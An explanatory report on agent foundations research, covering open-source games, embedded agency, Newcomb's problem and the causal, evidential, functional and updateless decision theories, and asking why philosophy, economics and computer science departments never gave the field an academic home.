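# Why agent foundations research found no home in philosophy, economics or computer science departments

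## What is agent foundations research, and who has done it?

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what it means for an agent to be rational when it is limited, is part of the world it reasons about, and may be predicted or copied by others. Philosophy, economics and computer science have all studied rational decision for decades, but most of the early work in agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff worried about AI systems more capable than people, and thought nobody could trust such a system without first understanding, in theory, what it would mean for the system to reason and choose well. Much of what they studied, though, makes sense without any view about the future of AI.

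### A program that others can read

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the players are programs that play the game once, and each receives the other's source code before it moves. Game theorists call this an open-source game. The people who write the programs are in a "program equilibrium" when none of them could do better by changing only their own program. Researchers have begun to try open-source games on language models, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

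The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz found a very simple way to get cooperation in such a game: write a program that compares the opponent's code with its own and cooperates only if the two match exactly. Two copies then cooperate, and neither programmer gains by submitting something else. But the program defects against an opponent that behaves identically if their code differs by even one character. The program in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) instead searches every string of up to k characters for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit this program as long as its proof system is sound, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent will too.

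When the program meets its own copy, both cooperate if k is large enough. One might expect both to defect, since each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither search seems likely to find a proof. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic: if a formal system can prove that a proof of a statement P would make P true, then it can prove P. Let P be "the copy cooperates". It follows from the code that a short enough proof of P would trigger cooperation, and so make P true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees a proof of P that both searches find. The mirror-image program seems more trusting, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, but by the same reasoning two copies of it defect against each other.

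These programs are simple, but they do not fit the usual picture of an agent that stands outside the world and acts on it. Embedded agency is the situation of an agent that is part of the environment it models and acts on, and also the study of that situation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. The readable program is in Emmy's position, because its official output is a single move but its code also affects the outcome when the opponent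 reads it.

There is a respectable mathematical theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is an idealised learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equivalent theory for agents like Emmy, and acknowledged that nobody had one.

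Emmy's problem arises even in easy choices. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows its own code well enough to work out that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then zero, so the standard formula for what to expect from taking the five requires dividing by zero. An agent that works with proofs may even take the five. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that looks for a proof of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and takes the ten if the search fails. Given enough time, it finds such a proof, again because of Löb's theorem. It can prove that the ten would bring it nothing, because it does not take the ten and, in logic, a false supposition implies anything. To compare its options sensibly, it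 would have to reason about a counterpossible, which is a supposition that something logically or mathematically impossible is true. In this case, the supposition is that a fixed program returns an output that it does not return. Most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover such suppositions.

Another difficulty is logical uncertainty, which arises because computing power is limited. A reasoner is logically uncertain about a statement when logic or computation already settles whether it is true, but the reasoner has not worked out the answer. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, which takes in a ball at the top and releases it from one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still have no idea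 where the ball will come out, because the mechanism is too complicated to trace. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The proof-searching programs also show the effect of limited computation. Suppose the one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect faces an opponent that always defects. An undergraduate could prove by hand that this opponent will defect, but if the program may search only ten characters, it finds no proof, cooperates and loses. Critch and colleagues estimate that with a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it would find the proof and defect.

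### Newcomb's problem

Anyone who has a program's code can often predict what the program will do by running it. The prediction then comes before the choice, and it is not obvious whether the chooser should treat the prediction as settled. Philosophers had been arguing about this for decades before MIRI took it up. Robert Nozick published the central example in 1969 and called it Newcomb's problem, after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it.

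The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard statement of Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

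| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should judge an act by what it would cause. The boxes are already full or empty, nothing the agent does now can change that, and in either case taking both brings an extra $1,000. So CDT recommends taking both. (The same pattern of argument fails for a student who decides not to study on the grounds that they will either pass or fail anyway. Studying affects whether the student passes, whereas the choice of boxes does not affect what is in them.)

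Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should judge an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. Someone who learns that they have taken only the opaque box learns that it very probably contains the million, so EDT recommends taking only that box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box can expect $990,000 on average, and people who take both can expect $11,000. With these sums, EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

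Defenders of one-boxing say that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who receives $1 million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also grant that it is rational to become disposed to take one box in preparation for such a predictor, but insist that the act itself is irrational. This distinction between disposition and act is easy to draw for a person, but it is less clear how it helps someone writing a program, since the program is the disposition.

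David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma turns into a Newcomb problem when the two players are psychological twins, each of whom thinks as the other does. Two copies of one program are twins in the strictest sense, and the two literatures disagree about what they should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a twin does better to defect, because cooperating is good evidence that the other twin cooperates but does not cause it. Soares and Fallenstein argued that causal reasoning gets this wrong because it ignores the fact that logic constrains the copies to act alike. They did not claim to know how to correct the mistake. It is unclear, for instance, whether a second program counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or if it only does the same thing 98 per cent of the time.

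### From 2000 to 2024

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation that became MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. According to MIRI's January 2024 account, the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was quite wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making such systems safe. From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly tried to build communities of people interested in existential risk and in clear thinking.

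MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would turn to technical research, doing less public outreach and concentrating on mathematics. One reason it gave was that speculative, interdisciplinary work on AI risk got little academic "traction", whereas any mathematician with the right background could work on a crisply stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog. MIRI gave the same reason for preferring mathematics to philosophy. So MIRI did not begin the programme intending to do without academics.

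On 23 December 2014, MIRI released Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda and six supporting papers in a post titled *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda was originally titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", and the title containing "Agent Foundations" dates from July 2016. Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an example to defend theoretical work. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no position dictates the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can complete that search, but practical chess programs can be understood as approximations of it. The agenda was meant to lead to a similar description of intelligence in general.

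One of Soares and Fallenstein's criteria for choosing problems was that they be "uncrowded". They considered program verification crucial, for example, but left it out mainly because a lively research community already worked on it. An agenda chosen this way was likely to consist of topics in which few departments had a specialist.

MIRI did not focus on the agenda for long. In July 2016, it announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which would take about half of its researchers' time (*New paper*, 2016). From 2017 to 2020 it focused on engineering-heavy work, which Soares judged in December 2020 to have "largely failed". The best-known statement of the older agenda, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency", was posted in full in November 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to MIRI, and followed as a paper in February 2019. The agent foundations team continued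 at the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. The following June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. Their doubts were about timing, and MIRI praised the team's work in the same announcement. In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had applied for grants and looked for jobs but had not yet secured funding, and he was mostly setting that worry aside to get back to research.

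MIRI was never the only place where people worked on these questions. Critch, Dennis and Russell wrote their paper at the University of California, Berkeley. Cole Wyeth was at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, when they wrote *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They set out to prove that AIXI fails as an embedded agent in the ways others had commonly asserted. Work outside MIRI continues, and LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* lists conferences at Carnegie Mellon University among the events for 2025 and 2026.

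### What a department supplies

Agent foundations research has involved university authors and university conference rooms, so the claim that it had no home needs explaining. A university department does several things for a subject. It pays researchers' salaries and, if they have tenure, keeps paying them after colleagues lose interest. It trains doctoral students, who spend years learning which problems are open and which methods count. Its members referee one another's papers for journals and conferences, which gives readers some assurance that competent people have checked the results. It awards degrees and titles that outsiders recognise. When somebody retires, it can advertise for a successor, so the subject can continue after the people who started it have left.

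MIRI could do some of this. It paid researchers, published technical reports, ran workshops and took visiting fellows. But it could not award doctorates, and the team's position depended on keeping the confidence of a few senior people, as events in the summer of 2024 showed.

In this report, a line of research has a home when departments routinely do these things for it. It does not need its own department. Philosophers have built careers on Newcomb's problem, which has never had one. One professor's paper is not enough if no student can expect to train in the subject and no committee would consider hiring in it. Having a home is therefore a matter of degree, and parts of a programme may have one even if the whole does not.

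How far did agent foundations lack a home in this sense, and why? The three fields may have applied standards that excluded good work because it fell between disciplines. The work may have failed to meet reasonable standards. Or the researchers may have seldom sought a place in these fields. These explanations could all be true, and their importance may differ between philosophy, economics and computer science.

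## How do philosophy, economics and computer science divide the study of decisions?

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all written about Newcomb's problem, but rarely to answer the same question. A paper that advances the philosophical debate may contain nothing an economist would call a result, and a philosopher may not see what a good theorem about equilibrium has to do with rationality. To judge how the three fields treated agent foundations, one needs to know what people in each field normally expect of work on decisions.

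### What philosophers ask

Philosophers who work on decision theory ask what it is rational to do, given what one believes and wants. They test a theory mostly by inventing a situation, working out what the theory recommends in it, and asking whether that recommendation is believable. Every well-known theory recommends something odd in some situation, so these cases seldom settle the matter on their own. Philosophers also have to give general reasons for a theory and show how it bears on what others have already written. They publish in journals and in books from university presses.

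Causal decision theory (CDT) grew out of Nozick's 1969 paper, which gave an argument for each answer to Newcomb's problem. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned the argument for taking both boxes into a formula. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Gibbard and Harper instead used the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to perform the act, the outcome would follow". If the agent assigns probability p to the opaque box being full, their formula values taking that box alone at p × $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000 more, whatever p is. David Lewis gave another formulation in 1981. James Joyce's 1999 book supplied a representation theorem, which is a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Anyone who proposed a rival after that was competing with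 a theory that had an exact definition, a set of axioms and twenty years of replies to objections.

The cases can look frivolous to outsiders. In the dialogue *Newcomb University*, a character named Causey has been sticking fingers into devices that look just like electrical outlets, and has recently learned that some of them were ordinary outlets, so there was no need. The footnotes help make the dialogue a recognisable contribution to the field. They connect a visitor's comment on all this to the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, the complaint that one-boxers end up with more money, and cite discussions of it by Lewis, Joyce and others.

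A case doesn't have to be realistic, either. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection devoted entirely to the subject, Spencer calls the familiar version "fantastical", though he thinks realistic versions might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Some philosophers object that no case could fit the problem's description. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes a challenge to describe, in full, a case in which a rational chooser could have the probabilities the problem requires. Its reply begins with a facility where a predictor examines each participant before they see the boxes.

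After half a century, philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about it in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39 per cent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent one box. Most of the rest gave some other answer. These percentages exclude 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Only 44 people were excluded for the same reasons on the question about normative ethics, so Newcomb's problem is a specialist topic even within philosophy.

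The specialists are much less divided. A post written for LessWrong readers, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks the answers down by field:

| Group | Number answering | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The post's author called the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". The figures could equally mean that people who study the arguments longest come to see that two-boxing is right. The survey isn't enough to establish either reading, since people trained by two-boxers may simply absorb the view, and 48 is a small number. It does suggest that most referees of a paper defending one-boxing would reject its conclusion. But that alone does not keep such a paper out. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, edited the collection that Spencer reviewed, and Cambridge University Press published it.

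### What economists ask

Economic theorists start from preferences, which people reveal by choosing, and seldom ask directly which choice is rational. They prove what must be true of anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions. For example, suppose someone can compare any two of a finite set of options, and prefers A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C. One of the simplest representation theorems shows that each option can then be given a number, its utility, so that the person always picks the available option with the highest number.

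Leonard Savage proved a far more ambitious theorem in 1954, for choice under uncertainty. He described an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, then probabilities can be assigned to the states and utilities to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the act with higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are essentially unique. Savage derived the probabilities from the preferences, so he did not have to assume that people already have probabilities in mind.

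Economists have wondered why they want so many of these theorems. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) point out that a set of axioms and its equivalent rule fit any data equally well. If 78 per cent of people in a data set choose consistently with utility maximisation, the same 78 per cent choose consistently with the axioms. They argue that axioms are a means of honest persuasion. Somebody who finds it absurd to maximise a function when human feelings are at stake may readily accept that their preferences should be complete and transitive, and the theorem shows that accepting this means accepting maximisation too. Axioms can also help economists choose between theories that are too undeveloped to test, or that nobody can test directly.

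In some ways this seems to suit agent foundations. Gilboa and colleagues think axioms are more useful for general frameworks than for narrow theories, and more compelling when they describe rational behaviour than when they describe particular kinds of irrationality. But they also report that economists want axioms to concern observable data, preferably choices. Economists tend to trust a theory of probability based on which acts people prefer over one based on which events people say are more likely. A theory about an agent's source code, or about the other places where the same computation runs, does not start from such data.

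The standard has critics inside the field. In *Rationality of belief* (2012), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who had proved representation theorems of their own, object that economic theory reduces rationality to internal consistency. They argue that consistency is too weak a test because it does not separate rational beliefs from irrational ones, and that the usual approach cannot describe how a person forms initial beliefs. Researchers at MIRI would find these complaints familiar.

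Newcomb's problem becomes a modelling question when it reaches an economist. To apply Savage's theorem, one must first list the states of the world. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", taking both boxes wins in each, as in the causal argument. But somebody could also describe the states by whether the predictor is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
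| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

With this second list of states, neither act is better in every state. Weighting the payoffs by the probability that a reliable predictor is right gives the same expected values as EDT, which favor taking one box. A causal decision theorist will object that the list is illegitimate, because once the box is full, the agent's choice determines whether the predictor was right. That may well be correct, but it is a philosophical argument about which states to use, and it does not follow from Savage's axioms. Requiring consistent preferences does not settle the matter either. A single choice between two options cannot violate transitivity, so the one-boxer and the two-boxer can both meet that requirement.

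Economists also study games, where the central idea is equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They check this by holding the other players' strategies fixed, much as a two-boxer holds the contents of the box fixed. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) drops this assumption for games in which players take turns. The usual solution treats earlier moves as independent of what a player later decides. The paper instead lets earlier moves depend on correct predictions of later ones, and derives a different equilibrium. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) does something similar for games in which players choose without seeing one another's moves. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* treats one-boxers and two-boxers as equally rational but making opposite assumptions. Showing what follows from each assumption is enough for a game theorist, but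 many philosophers would say that it leaves out the interesting question of which assumption is true.

Such theorems usually appear in economics journals, and their authors can defend them in more than one way. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theory*, distinguish between studying economic phenomena, developing tools, and studying economics itself as a science, and note that one theorem can often fit several of these categories. A theorem about programs that read each other's code might count as a tool, but its author would be wise to explain how an economist could use it.

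### What computer scientists ask

Theoretical computer scientists ask what a machine can compute, how much time and memory it needs, and what guarantees they can prove about its output. A typical result is an algorithm with a proof of how well it performs, or a proof that no algorithm can do better. Researchers publish these results mainly in refereed conference proceedings, which carry as much weight in this field as journals.

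Computer science differs most clearly from economics in how it studies equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random. Economists therefore knew that what they wanted to study always exists in such games. Computer scientists wanted to know how long it takes to find one. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that, even with two players, finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody then had a fast general method. Their theorem is consistent with Nash's, but it casts doubt on the idea that real players will reach an equilibrium just because one exists.

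Someone trained in computer science is likely to want to know how Newcomb's predictor works. If it predicts a program by running it, it needs at least roughly as much time as the program takes. But if the program has enough time to run the predictor on its own code, it can read the forecast and do the opposite, so no predictor can be right about every program of this sort. The philosophers' version of the problem stipulates that the predictor is reliable, whereas in this version its reliability depends on how much computing power the predictor and the program each have.

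If one does accept the stipulation, the problem can become a short calculation. Computer science has made it a worked example with a known solution, though philosophers still treat it as their main open dispute. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) writes it as a probabilistic program, with $1 certainly in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other. Because the predictor is perfect, taking both boxes yields $1 and taking only the uncertain box yields $10, so the paper concludes in favour of one box. It also calls it "generally accepted" that a formalisation which ignores the statistical correlation between prediction and choice gives a wrong answer. Causal decision theorists think one ought to ignore that correlation, and 73 per cent of the specialists in the PhilPapers Survey agreed with them about the boxes.

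Once an agent can learn, the question changes again, to how quickly it comes to favour an option and how much it loses on the way. Imagine a program that plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times and keeps a running average of what each option has paid. If the predictor is right in 99 per cent of rounds whichever option the program picks, the program will come to favour one box without any view about causation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) introduces Newcomb's problem in this setting and argues that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent its causal structure. Philosophers would seldom apply the test in its title, worst-case performance.

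None of these boundaries is strict. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses causal models, which owe much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to examine Nozick's two lines of reasoning. But a paper that crosses a boundary still has to satisfy referees in some field.

### How academics judge work from other fields

The best-known study of how academics judge work across disciplines is *How Professors Think* (2009), by the Harvard sociologist Michèle Lamont. She studied panels that award fellowships in the humanities and social sciences, where professors from different disciplines have to agree on a ranking. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) describes the sample, which covered twelve panels from five American competitions over two years. The researchers did 81 interviews, 66 of them with 49 panel members and the rest with programme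 officers and panel chairs, and sat in on three panels.

Michèle Lamont called philosophy a "problem discipline" in an interview quoted by Harry (2009) in *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers*, on the academic blog Crooked Timber. She said that philosophers do not believe non-philosophers are qualified to evaluate their work, and that they think their discipline is more demanding than others. Panelists from other fields often put this down to misplaced superiority. *Rate Your Professors*, n+1's review of Lamont's book, reports that a geographer found the philosophy proposals "absolutely unintelligible" and that an official had to ask one panel for more leniency towards the philosophers.

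In her post *Evaluative cultures*, Lamont (2009) wrote that economists see excellence as an objective property of the proposal itself, with a clear line between first-rate work and the rest. She traced their unusually strong agreement about quality to a shared culture of mathematical formalism. The economist John Quiggin, commenting under the post, largely accepted this description and was surprised that other disciplines could think differently.

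These portraits rest on limited evidence. Only two of the panelists interviewed were philosophers, two were economists and none were computer scientists, so the accounts of philosophy and economics draw largely on what academics in general believe about them. Lamont (2009), in *Disciplinary pecking order, what defines theory, what is a philosopher*, also conceded that philosophy's isolation might reflect who sat on the panels, since analytic philosophers have closer ties with fields such as linguistics and cognitive psychology. A panel of logicians and computer scientists might have found the same proposals clear.

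Mallard and colleagues found, drawing on their whole sample of interviews, that panelists think a mixed panel is fair when it judges each proposal by the standards of the field it comes from. Scholars had supposed that fairness meant applying the same general criteria to everything. Judging by field protects a historian from being marked down for not proving theorems, but it gives much less protection to a proposal that comes from no established field. If a paper mixes an invented case, a fixed-point theorem and a claim about computer programs, the panel has to decide which field's standards apply before it can be fair in this sense, and the paper may fall short of whichever standards it picks.

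According to n+1, English departments, which have no single agreed method, took in many philosophers whom philosophy departments had rejected, along with interdisciplinary projects that would otherwise have had no home. Fields united by a method gain influence from it but have less use for outsiders who do not share it. Agent foundations borders on economics and analytic philosophy, neither of which has English's reputation for openness.

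*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) measures the size of the disadvantage, which interviews cannot show, using all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants chose from 1,238 field codes and stated what share of the project belonged to each. The paper scores each proposal's spread of fields with a measure that biologists use for species diversity. The score runs from 0, for a proposal in a single field, to 1, and is higher when a proposal divides its effort more evenly between fields and when those fields are more distantly related.

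Success fell steadily as the score rose. On the fitted curve, a proposal scoring 0 has a just over 20 per cent chance of success, and one scoring 1 has just under 15 per cent. The pattern held in nearly all fields and after allowing for the type of university. More investigators slightly improved a project's chances, so the disadvantage came from the mixture of subjects, not the size of the team. The Australian scheme puts philosophy, economics and computing in three separate top-level divisions, so a project spread evenly across them would score near the maximum.

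Bromham and colleagues could not tell why interdisciplinary proposals are funded less often. Assessors may be unable to judge every part of a mixed proposal, or such proposals may be harder to explain, or they may be worse on average. Even with the drop from 20 to 15 per cent, many interdisciplinary projects in the sample won money. If agent foundations got almost no foothold in universities, a general prejudice against mixed subjects is unlikely to be the whole reason.

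### A meeting place for the three fields

Researchers have also brought these particular fields together before. In April 1985 Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at IBM, circulated a call for papers for a small conference in Monterey, California, the following March. In *Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning About Knowledge*, Halpern (1985) wrote that philosophers had done most of the research on reasoning about knowledge, but that it had turned out to matter for artificial intelligence, distributed systems and cryptography, and that linguists and economists were taking an interest. He wanted to bring all these groups together. He listed "resource-bounded knowledge" as a topic, meaning models of reasoners with limited reasoning power. Most of the programme committee were computer scientists, but it included the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Richmond Thomason.

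The conference became known as TARK. Its first volume, listed in dblp's *1st TARK 1986*, includes Jaakko Hintikka on knowledge in philosophy and Robert Moore on knowledge in artificial intelligence. The game theorist Robert Aumann covered the third field in *Reasoning About Knowledge in Economics* (1986). Other papers are on subjects close to those MIRI took up almost thirty years later. The index rankdblp lists Moshe Vardi on logical omniscience, Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson on games played by computing machines, and Raymond Smullyan on logicians who reason about themselves. It also shows that in 1988 Haim Gaifman spoke on self-referential puzzles, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler on games whose payoffs depend on what the players know.

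By the sixth meeting, in 1996, the organisers had renamed the conference from "Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning about Knowledge" to "Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge". That year's proceedings included papers by Pearl on causation and counterfactuals and by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein on agents who forget what they have already done, according to dblp. Gilboa edited the next volume, according to dblp's *7th TARK 1998*. dblp's *Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* lists sixteen meetings by 2017, including ones in Siena, Singapore and Chennai.

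So universities were familiar with the subject matter of agent foundations, and referees from several fields had judged papers on it. But most of the people who made TARK work already had positions elsewhere. Aumann was an eminent game theorist before he went to Monterey, and Stalnaker was a well-known philosopher. They could spend a few days every other year on questions between the fields because their work within one field had already earned them a job. A young researcher could publish a paper at TARK but still needed one department to award a doctorate and another to offer a post.

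## What do updateless and functional decision theory say?

Between 2009 and 2017, people at MIRI and on LessWrong proposed three closely related decision theories. All three recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does, but their reasoning differs from EDT's, and so do their recommendations on some other problems. They are the part of agent foundations closest to ordinary philosophy because they are alternatives to CDT and EDT.

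### From timeless to functional decision theory

Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both multiplying 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how each works, but has not done the multiplication, sees 56,088 on the Martian display and knows that the other shows the same, though neither calculator has affected the other. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, used this example to argue that ordinary causal models are incomplete. In such a model, once an observer knows everything that went into two separate devices, looking at one should reveal nothing more about the other. Here it does, because both displays depend on a result the observer has not worked out. Yudkowsky proposed adding that result to the model as though it were a common cause of both displays.

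An agent's decision is the result of a calculation, and an accurate predictor may do the same calculation or an equivalent one. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent chooses as if it were determining the result of that calculation wherever it takes place. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) develops the idea over more than a hundred pages.

LessWrong's members had heard of TDT well before they could read about it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon and tried to build an alternative from ideas already discussed on the forum. The post appeared six days before Yudkowsky's sketch of TDT. Dai was a cryptographer and programmer. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, his 1998 proposal for digital money, b-money, was among the sources of the bitcoin white paper.

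Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program with source code S. It receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The universe is a larger program that runs S in one or more places. If S returns Y when given X, it does so everywhere the universe runs it, and any logically equivalent program returns Y too. The agent should therefore work out how the whole universe would run for each Y it might return, and return the Y with the highest expected utility. Dai writes the expected utility of Y as the sum of P_Y(E) × U(E) over every possible history E, where P_Y(E) is the probability of E supposing that S returns Y, and U(E) is how much the agent values E.

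The agent still counts what happens in the possibilities that X rules out, if they depend on what it would do on seeing X. The theory came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT) because the agent doesn't begin by discarding those possibilities.

In February 2010 Dai corrected a fault in updateless decision theory (UDT), which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with a coin. An agent sees how the coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if it would have asked for a different sum had the coin landed the other way. In the first version of UDT, the agent chooses its answer to heads by guessing its answer to tails. If it expects to say "$10" on tails, it does best to say "$10" on heads as well, so it can end up with $10 when it could have had $20. In the corrected version, the agent compares whole policies, which map each possible observation to an act.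 Always asking for $20 is worth $20, always asking for $10 is worth $10, and the two policies that ask for different sums on heads and tails are worth nothing, so the agent asks for $20.

Most philosophers met these ideas in the form Yudkowsky and Soares gave them in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A functional decision theorist regards a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Philosophers had also proposed the main ideas. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier with advocating the choice of whole policies in 1994, and say that Wolfgang Spohn independently discovered the idea of changing the output of the decision procedure, not just the physical act.

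### The formulas side by side

EDT, CDT and FDT all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. They differ over what the agent should imagine when it considers an act. In slightly simplified notation, and with UDT added, the rules are:

- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x).
- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).
- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(F(x) = a)).
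- UDT: choose the policy π with the highest E(V | F = π), then perform π(x).

V is the utility of the outcome, which these examples measure in dollars. E(V | …) is the average of V, weighted by the agent's probabilities, under the supposition written after the bar. ACT is what the agent does, and a is one of the acts available to it. OBS is what the agent observes, and x is what it has actually observed. F is the function that the agent's decision procedure computes, so F(x) is the procedure's output after the agent observes x. π is a policy, and π(x) is the act it prescribes after the agent observes x.

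The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and requires a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The expression "do(ACT = a)" means setting the act to a directly, recalculating everything downstream of it, and leaving the rest unchanged. An agent following FDT needs a larger diagram, with arrows from the output F(x) to everything that depends on it, including the agent's own movements and any accurate prediction of them.

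FDT also handles observations differently from EDT and CDT. Agents following those theories first narrow their beliefs to the cases that fit the observation x and then compare acts. In the FDT formula, x only determines which output the agent imagines changing, so situations where it would have seen something else still count. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, but wrote about acts for simplicity. That version is very close to UDT. The remaining difference is that they put logical facts into a causal diagram, whereas, according to LessWrong, Dai hoped to condition on them as EDT conditions on acts.

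None of this changes ordinary expected utility theory. Joyce's representation theorem for CDT does not specify how an agent should imagine the results of an act, so Yudkowsky and Soares could keep the theorem and change only CDT's account of how to do this.

### Newcomb's problem, worked through

Yudkowsky and Soares compare three imaginary agents: Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. Each faces a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time.

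Eve calculates the EDT figures given earlier, 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for both, so she takes one box. As with the five- and ten-dollar bills, the calculation fails if she is already certain what she will do.

Carl's diagram has no arrow from his act to the contents of the box, so the probability that the box is full stays the same when he imagines a different act. As in Gibbard and Harper's formula, taking both boxes is then worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever that probability is, so Carl takes both.

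Fiona's diagram has arrows from F to her act and to the prediction. The probability that the box is full is 99 per cent when she imagines F returning "one box" and 1 per cent when she imagines it returning "two boxes". Her expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, the same as Eve's, so she takes one box.

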